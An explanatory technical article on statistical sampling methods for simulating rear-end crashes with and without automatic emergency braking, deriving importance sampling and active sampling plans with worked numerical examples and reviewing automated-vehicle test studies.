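# Active sampling for crash scenarios in the virtual testing of driver assistance and automated driving

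## Simulating crashes with and without a safety system

Active sampling is a statistical method for choosing which computer simulations to run when there are too many to run them all. Vehicle-safety researchers use it to estimate how many crashes a new safety system would prevent and how much less severe it would make the rest. They recreate real crashes on a computer, vary what the driver did, and run each variant with and without the system. A few dozen real crashes can yield tens of thousands of variants, which may take a powerful computer days to simulate.

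*Active Sampling* (Imberg, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that simulates a small batch of variants, trains a machine-learning model on the results, and uses the model's predictions to choose the next batch. Importance sampling, an older method, sets the sampling rate for each variant before the first run. A third approach trains a fast statistical model to imitate the simulator and takes the estimate from it. All three use the same kind of simulation to estimate the same few quantities.

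### Replaying a crash

Pre-crash safety systems act in the seconds before an impact, whereas seat belts and airbags act during it. Some assist a human driver, such as forward collision warning, which sounds an alarm, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes. Automated driving systems, which take over the whole driving task for at least part of a trip, need the same ability to avoid crashes. Yang (2025), in *Improving pre-crash safety systems*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes two common rules for triggering AEB. One brakes when the time left until impact falls below a fixed threshold, and the other brakes at about the last moment when full braking could still prevent the crash. Earlier braking would prevent more crashes, but it would also interrupt drivers who had the situation under control, so an engineer choosing a setting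 needs to know how much benefit each one provides.

Crash statistics can show whether a safety system works only long after launch, because it typically takes years before enough cars on the road have the system for a valid comparison (Olleja, 2024, *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*). Developers therefore use counterfactual simulation, which replays a crash with something changed, to estimate what would have happened if the car had had the system. The replay without the system is the baseline run, and the replay with it is the countermeasure run. Many papers call the countermeasure run the "treatment", a term borrowed from medicine.

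Simulations that compare crashes with and without a safety system need crashes to start from, and good crash data are scarce. Investigators reconstruct few crashes in detail because the work is expensive, and their databases leave out most mild crashes. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, add that the recorded crashes come from past traffic. Researchers can get around the shortage by making many variants of each real crash. They remove one driver's evasive action from a reconstructed crash and leave the cars' other movements unchanged, which produces a prototype event. A driver model, a set of rules for when and how hard the driver brakes, then replaces the removed action.

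Bärgman and colleagues built such a model for rear-end crashes, and the studies of active sampling use a version of it. As the following car closes in, the image of the car ahead grows on the driver's retina. The model divides the growth rate of the image's angular width by the width itself. A driver who is watching the road responds when this ratio reaches 0.2 per second, which at steady speeds means about five seconds to impact. A driver who is looking elsewhere at that moment does not respond until the glance ends. Braking starts half a second after the eyes return to the road, builds up quickly, and levels off at a maximum that differs between drivers, because many people brake less hard than the car allows even when they are about to crash. The outcome of a given prototype event therefore depends on how long the glance lasts beyond the critical moment and how hard the driver brakes.

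In an invented example, a car approaches a stationary one at 72 km/h, or 20 m/s. The ratio reaches 0.2 when the gap is 100 metres. The driver brakes weakly, at 3.7 m/s². If the brakes reach that level at once, the car needs 54 metres to stop.

- With eyes on the road (a glance of 0 seconds), the car covers 10 metres before braking begins and stops 36 metres short.
- After a 1-second glance it stops 16 metres short.
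- After 2 seconds, only 50 metres remain when braking begins, and the car hits at about 20 km/h.
- After 3 seconds it hits at about 48 km/h.
- After 5 seconds the impact comes before any braking, at the full 72 km/h.

Suppose that adding an AEB system to the same five scenarios prevents the 20 km/h crash, and reduces the 48 km/h impact to 18 km/h and the 72 km/h impact to 22 km/h.

### Why the scenarios multiply

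Real studies need many more than five scenarios because they vary the glance in finer steps, vary the braking too, and repeat the whole grid for every prototype event. Imberg and colleagues used 67 glance durations, from 0 to 6.6 seconds, and 15 braking levels, which makes 67 × 15 = 1,005 combinations for each prototype event. With 44 prototype events from Volvo's crash database, the total is 44,220 scenarios, each needing a baseline and a countermeasure run. The 88,440 runs took about 50 hours on a high-performance computer with 26 threads in parallel.

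Fifty hours is manageable, and the researchers ran the full set of simulations once so that they could check sampling methods against complete results. But each new parameter multiplies the total by its number of levels. Adding ten levels of initial speed would raise the time on the same computer to 500 hours, or three weeks. Adding ten levels of road friction as well would raise it to about seven months, and the team would have to start again whenever the engineers changed the braking software. *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation* (Yang, Imberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this growth as exponential in the number of parameters. A grid with ten levels for each of $k$ parameters, for example, has $10^k$ cells.

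Much of this work is also wasted. When the baseline run ends without a crash, the safety system has nothing to prevent, so the scenario contributes nothing to the estimate of its benefit. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 38.5% of the baseline scenarios ended in a crash. The share ranged from 0.04% to 100% across prototype events, with a median of 34%.

### The quantities to estimate

Three numbers describe each scenario $i$. The scenario weight $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the scenario occurs in real traffic. Researchers obtain it from recordings of everyday driving and of real crashes, which show how often drivers look away for a given time and how hard they brake. Since Yang and colleagues found no evidence that the two are correlated, they multiply the probability of the glance by the probability of the braking level. The baseline crash indicator $r_i$ is 1 if the baseline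 run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The outcome $y_i$ measures what the safety system changed. The target quantity is the average outcome over the baseline crashes, with each crash counted in proportion to its weight:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, r_i\, y_i}{\sum_i p_i\, r_i}$$

The numerator adds up the benefit, and the denominator is the overall probability of a baseline crash. An analyst knows every $p_i$ before running any simulations but learns $r_i$ and $y_i$ only from the simulator, which makes it hard to choose scenarios well.

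Different choices of $y$ give different measures of benefit. For the mean impact speed reduction, $y$ is the impact speed in the baseline run minus the impact speed in the countermeasure run, where a prevented crash has an impact speed of zero. For the crash avoidance rate, $y$ is 1 if the system prevents the crash and 0 if any crash still happens. For the injury risk reduction, $y$ is the difference between the two runs in the probability of injury. To calculate this probability, Yang and colleagues take the car's change of speed in the impact to be half the relative impact speed, assuming that the two cars have equal mass and do not bounce apart. They then use a published injury curve to convert the change of speed into the risk of at least a moderate injury.

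The simulated AEB system, an internal test version not on sale, had a crash avoidance rate of 84.5% across the complete set of runs. The mean impact speed fell from 26.3 to 3.0 km/h, and the mean injury risk fell from 2.7% to 0.2%. These figures apply to real driving only to the extent that drivers look away and brake as the model assumes.

The five scenarios from the rear-end example, with made-up weights, show how the formula works. The heavy weight on the attentive driver is realistic, because a glance of zero seconds has a probability of 0.854 in the glance data of Yang and colleagues.

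| Glance (s) | Weight $p$ | Baseline crash $r$ | Impact speed without / with AEB (km/h) | Reduction $y$ (km/h) | $p \cdot r$ | $p \cdot r \cdot y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 | no crash | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | no crash | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 20 / 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1 | 48 / 18 | 30 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 1 | 72 / 22 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
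| Sum | 1 | | | | 0.06 | 1.50 |

The true mean impact speed reduction is 1.50 / 0.06 = 25 km/h. The plain average of 20, 30 and 50 is 33 km/h, which is too high because the largest speed reduction occurs in the rarest crash. The crash avoidance rate is 0.04 / 0.06, or 67%, since AEB prevents only the crash after the 2-second glance.

With several prototype events, the analyst must also decide how much weight each one gets. Imberg and colleagues pooled all 44, so an event that crashes under many combinations of glance and braking has more influence than one that crashes under few. Bärgman and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, weighted the original crashes equally because each is one real case. The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a second prototype event has a baseline crash probability of 0.6 and a mean reduction of 10 km/h, against 0.06 and 25 km/h in the example.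 Pooling gives (1.5 + 6) / (0.06 + 0.6), or about 11 km/h, while averaging the two events equally gives 17.5 km/h. The results differ because they estimate different quantities, not because of sampling error, and a comparison between sampling methods makes sense only when both estimate the same quantity.

### Drawing scenarios at random

The plainest way to avoid running everything is to draw scenarios at random, each as often as it occurs in traffic, and to count what happens. This is simple random sampling, also known as standard Monte Carlo simulation. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, set out its properties for the task of estimating the probability $P$ of a rare event such as a crash. The share of crashes among $n$ runs is an unbiased estimate: over many repetitions it is right on average. Its relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of $P$,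 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

This formula does not depend on the number of parameters, so random drawing avoids the rapid growth in runs that makes a complete grid impractical. Beck and Zuev count this as its main strength. Its weakness is the $P$ in the denominator, which makes the error large when crashes are rare. The expression is then close to $1/\sqrt{nP}$, where $nP$ is the expected number of crashes in the sample. An error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, that takes about a million runs, and halving the error to 5% takes four million. At the speed of the computer that Imberg and colleagues used, a million runs would take more than three weeks.

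*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses the same formula to argue against plain random simulation for automated vehicles. The better the vehicle drives, the smaller $P$ becomes and the more runs an accurate estimate needs. Under common assumptions, the number of runs also grows exponentially with the severity an event must reach to count.

The shortage of crashes also makes it hard to estimate a system's benefit. In the five-scenario example, 100 random draws contain about six baseline crashes. The 5-second glance occurs once in 200 draws on average, so 61% of samples of 100 draws do not include it. Estimates of the mean reduction from samples without it centre on about 23 km/h instead of 25. The typical error of the estimated mean reduction is about 3.5 km/h with 100 draws and 1.1 km/h with 1,000. Nearly 70% of the variance (the square of the typical error)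 comes from the 5-second glance, although it accounts for one baseline crash in twelve.

Researchers who compare sampling methods measure such errors by the root mean squared error (RMSE). They repeat the whole sampling procedure many times, subtract the true value $\theta$ from each estimate, square the differences, average them, and take the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\hat\theta_m - \theta\right)^2}$$

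Here $\hat\theta_m$ is the estimate from repetition $m$ and $M$ is the number of repetitions. For example, if the true value is 25 km/h, estimates of 23, 25 and 28 km/h have an RMSE of about 2.1 km/h. The RMSE increases with both the scatter of the estimates and any systematic tendency to be too high or too low. Calculating it requires the true value, so Imberg and colleagues simulated every scenario before they tested any method. They then repeated each method 500 times, while Yang and colleagues used 200 repetitions.

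The analyst can use any sampling plan, not just one that draws scenarios at their natural frequency, as long as every scenario has some chance of being drawn and the analyst corrects for the plan afterwards. In the crash studies, for example, "simple random sampling" means that every scenario on the list has the same chance, however rare it is in traffic. The correction is inverse probability weighting, which divides each result by the chance of drawing it. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that a draw lands on scenario $i$, the estimate of the numerator of $\theta$ is the average of $p_i r_i y_i / \pi_i$ over the draws, and the estimate of the denominator is the average of $p_i r_i / \pi_i$.

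The example shows why this works. Suppose each of the five scenarios has a 0.2 chance of being drawn. Drawing the 2-second glance then contributes 0.80 / 0.2 = 4 to the numerator, the 3-second glance contributes 2.25, the 5-second glance 1.25, and the two harmless glances nothing. Each is equally likely, so the expected contribution is (0 + 0 + 4 + 2.25 + 1.25) / 5 = 1.5, which is the true numerator. The same calculation for the denominator gives 0.06. The ratio of the two estimates can be biased in small samples. For example, a single draw can only give 20, 30, 50 or no answer. The bias disappears as the sample grows.

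### Average benefit and worst failures

Engineers also run simulations to find situations in which a system fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers methods for finding any failure (called falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave other possible failures unexplored.

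That is not a problem if the aim is to find and fix a fault. In the example, a search for the most severe remaining impact would soon find the 5-second glance, where the car still hits at 22 km/h with AEB. The engineers would learn where to improve the system, but little about its average benefit. If they took a plain average over the two severe scenarios the search is likely to visit, the 3-second and 5-second glances, they would get 40 km/h instead of 25. To estimate the average, they need the scenario weights. Yang likewise distinguishes verifying that a system performs as expected, which requires only the range of situations it may meet, from estimating its effect on safety, which requires the probability of each situation.

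*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that one kind of simulation can serve all three purposes in the survey, because estimating the probability of failure also produces a collection of failures, from which the most likely is easy to pick out. This reasoning does not apply to estimating the average benefit. Suppose we added a sixth scenario to the five, with a weight of one in a million, in which the AEB system did nothing and the car struck at full speed. The mean speed reduction would fall by less than a thousandth of a kilometre per hour. There would be almost no reason to simulate the sixth scenario when estimating that mean, but an engineer looking for faults would want to see it first.

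## Fixing the sampling plan in advance by importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the scenarios that matter most for the estimate more often than they occur in traffic, using a plan fixed before the first run.

Importance sampling with a fixed plan has practical advantages that a more complex method must outweigh. Imberg and colleagues describe it as easy to implement and reliable under minimal assumptions. It needs no machine-learning model, and all the runs can start at once because no draw depends on an earlier result. In their study, one run took about 53 seconds on one of the computer's 26 threads. At that speed, an analyst with 4,000 threads could simulate 2,000 scenarios with and without the safety system in about a minute. A method that updates its plan after every ten scenarios would need 200 rounds, run one after another, which would take about three hours however many threads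 were available.

Fixed methods can also be more accurate than active sampling. In tests on synthetic data, Imberg and colleagues found that standard methods, including importance sampling, did slightly better when the outcome increased almost linearly with a variable known in advance.

### Why the weighted estimate is right on average

Imberg, Axelson-Fisk and Jonasson (2023), in *Optimal Subsampling Designs*, trace the weighted estimate to Hansen and Hurwitz (1943), who studied sampling from finite populations. For $n$ independent draws, where draw $j$ lands on scenario $i_j$, the full formula is

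$$\hat\theta = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{i_j} r_{i_j} y_{i_j} / \pi_{i_j}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{i_j} r_{i_j} / \pi_{i_j}}$$

With equal chances, the expected contribution of a draw in the five-scenario example was exactly the true numerator. The same holds under any plan. A draw lands on scenario $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and then contributes $p_i r_i y_i / \pi_i$, so its expected contribution is

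$$\sum_i \pi_i \cdot \frac{p_i r_i y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i p_i r_i y_i$$

The sampling probabilities cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. The cancellation fails only for a scenario that contributes to the sums but has no chance of being drawn. If the plan left out the 5-second glance, the estimate would stay about 2 km/h too low no matter how many draws the analyst made.

The error bars come from equally simple theory. Applied to a ratio, the general variance formula in *Optimal Subsampling Designs* gives a standard error of about

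$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{D}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\left[p_i r_i (y_i - \theta)\right]^2}{\pi_i}}, \qquad D = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

The deviation $y_i - \theta$ appears because a crash with the average outcome leaves the ratio unchanged, however often it is drawn. When only some of the scenarios have been simulated, the analyst estimates the sum from the draws, using the same weighting. In large samples, the interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contains the true value about 95% of the time.

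### The best possible plan

The plan affects the standard error only through the $\pi_i$ under the fraction line, so the best plan is the one that makes the sum smallest. Write $c_i = p_i r_i |y_i - \theta|$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2 = \left(\sum_i \frac{c_i}{\sqrt{\pi_i}} \sqrt{\pi_i}\right)^2 \le \sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\pi_i}$$

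The two sides are equal when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $c_i$. The ideal plan therefore draws each scenario in proportion to $p_i r_i |y_i - \theta|$, where $p_i$ is the scenario's weight in traffic, $r_i$ indicates whether it crashes, and $|y_i - \theta|$ is the distance between its outcome and the true mean. Imberg and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers other target quantities.

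In the five-scenario example, the true mean is 25 km/h and the three crashes have reductions of 20, 30 and 50 km/h. Their values of $c_i$ are 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, 0.015 × 5 = 0.075 and 0.005 × 25 = 0.125, which add up to 0.4. The ideal plan puts 50% of its draws on the 2-second glance, 19% on the 3-second glance, 31% on the 5-second glance and none on the two glances that end without a crash. The 5-second glance gets more draws than the 3-second glance, although it is a third as likely, because its reduction is much further from the mean.

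With 100 draws, the standard error under the ideal plan is 0.4 / (0.06 × 10), or 0.67 km/h. It is 3.5 km/h when the analyst draws scenarios by their weight in traffic. The variance is then 28 times as large, so drawing by weight takes about 2,800 draws to match 100 draws from the ideal plan.

The ideal plan cannot be used in practice, however, because calculating it requires the crash indicator and outcome of every scenario, as well as the true mean, and an analyst who knew all of these would not need to sample. The ideal plan also depends on which measure of benefit is being estimated. For the crash avoidance rate, the best shares in the example are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The 5-second glance gets the fewest draws because a crash that AEB fails to prevent counts the same at any speed. An analyst who fixes one plan for several measures has to compromise between them.

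### Two plans for emergency braking

A usable fixed plan replaces the unknown parts of the ideal plan with guesses. Imberg and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, tested two such plans on the 44 rear-end crashes.

Density sampling sets $\pi_i$ proportional to the scenario weight $p_i$. The weights then cancel in the estimate, which becomes a plain average over the sampled crashes. Density sampling is the best choice when nothing is known about which scenarios crash or how their outcomes differ, because the weight is then the only part of $c_i$ known to differ between scenarios.

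Severity sampling adds a guess about which crashes matter most. Yang and colleagues reason that AEB has more to gain in severe crashes, so the plan should draw these more often:

$$\pi_i \propto p_i \times o_i \times d_i \times m_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the glance duration, $d_i$ is the driver's maximum deceleration and $m_i$ is the highest impact speed that the prototype event can produce. Yang and colleagues first rescale all three to a range from 0.1 to 1. The lower limit must be above zero for the estimate to be valid. If a glance of zero seconds became a factor of zero, the sample would never include attentive drivers, who still crash in some prototype events. Finding $m_i$ takes 44 extra baseline runs, one per prototype event, with the longest glance and the weakest braking.

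The effect of the deceleration factor depends on whether deceleration is written as a positive or a negative number. Weaker braking makes a crash worse, and Imberg and colleagues state that the plan should favour scenarios with low deceleration. If deceleration is positive, from 3.75 to 10.25 m/s², ordinary rescaling gives the hardest braking a value of 1 and the weakest 0.1, which favours the mildest crashes. If it is negative, from −10.25 to −3.75 m/s², the weakest braking gets 1, as intended. Yang and colleagues write it both ways in the same paper and do not say which end becomes 1. The choice changes the odds of drawing the weakest rather than the hardest braking by a factor of 100. The estimate would be unbiased either way, because the weighting uses the probabilities actually applied, but the wrong sign would waste simulation runs, so it is worth checking before repeating the method.

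The five-scenario example has only one prototype event and one braking level, so $d$ and $m$ are constant and drop out. Rescaling the glance durations from 0–5 seconds to 0.1–1 gives factors of 0.1, 0.28, 0.46, 0.64 and 1. The table compares the resulting plan with the others for 100 draws.

| Plan | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 5 s | Standard error (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density sampling | 85% | 9% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.5 |
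| Severity sampling | 59% | 18% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Equal chances | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Ideal plan | 0% | 0% | 50% | 19% | 31% | 0.67 |

Compared with density sampling, severity sampling raises the share of draws that end in a baseline crash from 6% to 23% and cuts the variance to less than a fifth. Giving every scenario an equal chance of being drawn, which the crash studies call simple random sampling, performs even better, but only because the example is so small and its most common scenario is harmless.

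On the full list of scenarios the order reverses, and simple random sampling was among the worst methods that Imberg and colleagues tried, because the weights are very unequal. Some prototype events end in a crash at every combination of glance and braking, including a glance of zero seconds, which carries 85% of the weight. Simple random sampling selects that glance in only one draw in 67 on average. When it comes up, it counts 57 times as much as an average draw, so the estimate varies greatly with how often it comes up.

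### Plans that do worse than equal chances

A bad guess can give a worse estimate than no guess at all. Suppose an engineer expects severe crashes to matter most and assigns 80% of the draws to the 5-second glance, 19% to the 3-second glance and only 1% to the 2-second glance. The 2-second glance accounts for two thirds of all baseline crashes, so each draw of it must represent a great many crashes.

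In 37% of samples of 100 draws, the 2-second glance never comes up, and the estimate centres on 35 km/h instead of 25. In other samples it comes up two or three times, and the estimate falls to about 23 or 22. The RMSE is about 6 km/h, compared with 0.9 for equal chances. When the 2-second glance is missing, the standard error calculated from the draws is only about 1 km/h, so it does not reveal the actual error of about 10.

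Imberg and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in their artificial data. When they calculated a plan by treating a model's predictions as the true outcomes, the result was less accurate than simple random sampling. The loss was greatest where the model predicted poorly. A scenario whose predicted outcome is close to the mean has almost no chance of being drawn, and if the prediction is wrong, the scenario gets a very large weight on the rare occasions when it is drawn.

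Mixing in some equal-chance draws limits how much a poor plan can increase the standard error. If half of the draws follow the engineer's plan and half give every scenario the same chance, each scenario keeps at least half the probability it would have under equal-chance sampling. Compared with equal-chance sampling, the sum in the standard error formula can then be at most twice as large, and the standard error at most 41% higher. In the example, the mixture gives a standard error of 1.1 km/h. However, mixing also takes away some of the advantage of a perfect plan.

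### Importance sampling in tests of automated vehicles

Researchers testing automated vehicles had already used importance sampling to get accurate estimates from fewer simulations. Yang and colleagues cite de Gelder and Paardekooper (2017) and Zhao and colleagues (2016) as examples.

The University of Michigan has extended the method from single scenarios to whole trips through simulated traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out a test that estimates how often an automated vehicle crashes. The surrounding cars behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic, except that the test makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The estimated crash rate is

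$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i A_i, \qquad W_i = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. At each time step $k$, $P$ is the natural probability of what the surrounding cars do in the current traffic situation $s_k$, and $q$ is its probability in the test. Suppose a driver would cut in dangerously once in 10,000 such situations and the test raises this to once in 100. A crash that follows counts as one hundredth of a crash. If the trip needed two such manoeuvres, it counts as one ten-thousandth.

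To set which manoeuvres become more frequent, the test multiplies the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre of each surrounding car by the estimated probability that the manoeuvre leads to a crash. This approximates the ideal plan for estimating a crash rate, which is proportional to $p \times r$, with a prediction in place of the unknown $r$. The test alters the behaviour of only one car at a time, the one with the highest total of these products. All other cars keep their natural behaviour, so their factors in $W_i$ equal 1 and do not add to the scatter of the weights.

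The predicted crash probabilities come from a model of human driving, because the test treats the automated vehicle as a black box. The plan therefore directs too few draws to situations that a human driver would handle but the vehicle does not. Liu and colleagues guard against this by describing the altered car's behaviour as a weighted average of natural and dangerous driving, much like the half-and-half mixture. Their printed formula contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000, which cannot give probabilities, so anyone implementing the method should follow the description in words.

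Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. They ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban course, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. In an earlier check, the simulated traffic without the added danger had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method tunes the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics. The simulation also gave the vehicle the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect them.

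Liu and colleagues put the gain in efficiency at "orders of magnitude", though it depends heavily on how often the vehicle crashes. At Autoware's crash rate, plain random simulation would need about 33,000 miles to produce the 100 crashes required for a 10% error. For a vehicle as safe as an average human driver, it would need about 33 million miles, so a good sampling plan matters far more for the safer vehicle.

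## Learning the sampling plan during the simulations (active sampling)

A sampling plan fixed in advance works well only if the guess behind it is good. Active sampling replaces the guess with predictions from a model trained on the simulations run so far. Imberg and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2022 and published a revised version in *Technometrics* in 2024. They argue that the analyst no longer needs prior knowledge or a hand-made plan. The method also keeps the main strength of importance sampling. A wrong prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the model affects only which scenarios are chosen and the estimate uses only simulated results.

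### One round of the algorithm

The method works in rounds. In the study of 44 rear-end crashes, each round added ten scenarios.

1. The analyst draws a first batch at random under a simple starting plan, since there is nothing to learn from yet.
2. The simulator runs each scenario in the batch with and without the safety system.
3. A machine-learning model trains on all the results so far. For every scenario on the list, it predicts the probability of a baseline crash, $\hat r_i$, and the outcome if there is a crash, $\hat y_i$.
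4. The analyst checks the predictions against runs left out of the training. The typical size of the errors is $\sigma_i$. If the model fails the check, the next batch uses the starting plan again.
5. If the model passes, a formula turns $\hat r_i$, $\hat y_i$, $\sigma_i$ and the current estimate of the mean into a new probability for each scenario.
6. The analyst draws the next batch at random with these probabilities and simulates it.
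7. Inverse probability weighting turns the new results into an estimate, which the analyst pools with those from earlier batches. The standard error follows from the same data.
8. Sampling stops when the standard error falls below a target set in advance or the number of rounds reaches a limit. Otherwise the next round begins at step 3.

### Training and checking the model

Step 3 can use any prediction method. Imberg and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of the runs. Their forests had 100 trees and three inputs: the glance duration, the driver's maximum deceleration and the highest impact speed that the prototype event can produce. Using this speed instead of the event's identity lets the forest apply what it has learned from one event to similar ones. An ordinary regression with separate effects for each of the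 44 events would need at least 88 variables.

Finding those speeds took the same 44 extra runs as for severity sampling. These runs counted towards the total number of simulations and helped to train the model, but they were left out of the estimate. The estimate divides each result by the run's probability of being selected, and these runs had no such probability because the analyst chose them deliberately.

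Each tree's random selection leaves out some of the runs, and these serve as test data. The errors need to be measured on these left-out runs because a model that has memorised its training runs predicts them almost perfectly, and a $\sigma$ calculated from those errors would be far too small. Some scenarios would then get the extreme weights that a bad plan produces.

For numerical outcomes such as the impact speed reduction, the check in step 4 uses $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. If $R^2$ on left-out runs is zero or less, the model is no better than the average. For yes/no outcomes, the 2024 version requires an accuracy above zero and a model that has converged and is not trivial. The accuracy rule is very weak, because if 38.5% of baseline runs end in a crash, as in the later study by Yang and colleagues,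 always predicting "no crash" is right 61.5% of the time. A more useful test would require the model to beat that constant prediction.

The two versions of the method also start with different sampling plans. The 2022 preprint draws scenarios in proportion to their weights, while the 2024 version gives every scenario the same chance. The 2024 paper presents the algorithm for estimation problems in general, with no separate symbol for the weights, and equal chances make sense when there are no weights. In crash simulation, however, the weights are known before the first run, and equal chances were among the worst plans on the 44,220 scenarios. Sampling in proportion to the weights is therefore the better starting plan there, and the formula for the probabilities leads to the same choice.

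Learning the sampling plan adds little computing time. All the training and planning for 200 rounds took about a minute on a laptop, roughly as long as one simulation took on a single thread of the large computer. To save time, the researchers retrained less often as the data grew: after every 10 new scenarios up to 100, every 25 up to 500 and every 50 up to 1,000.

On artificial data, Imberg and colleagues got more accurate estimates with batches of 10 than with batches of 50 because the sampling plan improved sooner, although the difference shrank with more rounds. Larger batches make better use of a computer that can run many simulations at once.

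### From predictions to probabilities

The derivation starts from the sum in the standard error formula for importance sampling:

$$\sum_i \frac{\left[p_i r_i (y_i - \theta)\right]^2}{\pi_i}$$

Imberg and colleagues treat the unknown $r_i$ and $y_i$ as random, with probabilities given by the model, and look for the plan that minimizes the expected value of the sum.

With probability $1 - \hat r_i$, scenario $i$ has no baseline crash and its term is zero. With probability $\hat r_i$, it has a crash and its term contains $(y_i - \theta)^2$. The expected value of this square is $(\hat y_i - \theta)^2 + \sigma_i^2$, the squared distance from the prediction to the mean plus the variance of the prediction error. For example, if the speed reduction is equally likely to be 20 or 40 km/h, the prediction is 30 and $\sigma_i$ is 10. If $\theta$ is 25, the squared distances are 25 and 225, which average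 125, and the formula also gives 25 + 100 = 125.

The expected sum is therefore

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i^2 v_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad v_i = \hat r_i\left[(\hat y_i - \theta)^2 + \sigma_i^2\right]$$

It has the same form as the sum for the ideal plan, with $p_i\sqrt{v_i}$ in place of $c_i$, and the same inequality gives the best probabilities:

$$\pi_i \propto p_i \sqrt{\hat r_i\left[(\hat y_i - \hat\theta)^2 + \sigma_i^2\right]}$$

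The current estimate $\hat\theta$ replaces the unknown true mean. If every prediction were certain and correct, $\hat r_i$ would equal $r_i$, $\sigma_i$ would be zero, and the formula would give the ideal plan.

The weight $p_i$ and the distance $\hat y_i - \hat\theta$ work as they do in the ideal plan, but the crash probability appears under the square root. A scenario with a 1% chance of crashing therefore gets a tenth as many draws as a certain crash, rather than a hundredth. Suppose the list contains one certain crash and 100 scenarios that each crash with probability 1%, all with the same weight and distance from the mean. On average, one of the 100 will crash. A plan proportional to $\hat r$ would rarely draw that scenario and, when it did, would have to multiply its result by a very large number. Drawing in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat r}$ makes the expected sum 40% smaller.

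The prediction error $\sigma_i$ keeps a scenario in the plan even when its predicted outcome is close to the mean. It also reduces the influence of predicted differences between crashes when the model's predictions are too inaccurate to distinguish them. In the five-scenario example, the ideal plan draws the 5-second glance 1.7 times as often as the 3-second glance. With the same predicted outcomes, this ratio falls to 0.8 when $\sigma$ is 10 km/h. When $\sigma$ is 100 km/h, it falls to 0.34, almost exactly the ratio of the weights.

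Even when $\sigma$ is large, the plan does not return fully to the scenario weights, because $\hat r_i$ multiplies the whole bracket and still favours likely crashes. If the model cannot predict crashes either, $\hat r_i$ is the same for every scenario and the plan depends only on the weights $p_i$, which is why they are the natural starting plan. The measured error determines how cautious the plan is, so the analyst does not have to decide how many equal-chance draws to mix in, as with a fixed plan. Without $\sigma$, this becomes the plug-in plan that did worse than simple random sampling on artificial data.

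In a random forest, $\hat r_i$ can be exactly zero when every tree votes "no crash". The scenario then has no chance of being drawn, whatever the value of $\sigma_i$, and the estimate is biased if the scenario would have led to a crash. Implementations should give $\hat r_i$ a small positive lower limit.

The formula also works for the crash avoidance rate. In that case, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability that the system prevents the crash, and the outcome's variance is $\hat y_i(1 - \hat y_i)$. The avoidance rate was 84.5% in the full set of runs by Yang and colleagues. At that rate, a crash that AEB will certainly fail to prevent gets more than five times as many draws as an equally common crash that it will certainly prevent.

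### The plan in the five-scenario example

Suppose that, after a few batches, the model predicts that long glances lead to crashes, but its predictions for short glances are still uncertain. The prediction error is 10 km/h for every scenario, and the current estimate of the mean is 25 km/h.

| Glance (s) | Weight $p$ | Crash probability $\hat r$ | Predicted reduction $\hat y$ (km/h) | $\sqrt{\hat r[(\hat y - 25)^2 + 10^2]}$ | Share of draws |
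|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 15 | 1.4 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 15 | 6.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 20 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1 | 30 | 11.2 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.005 | 1 | 50 | 26.9 | 5% |

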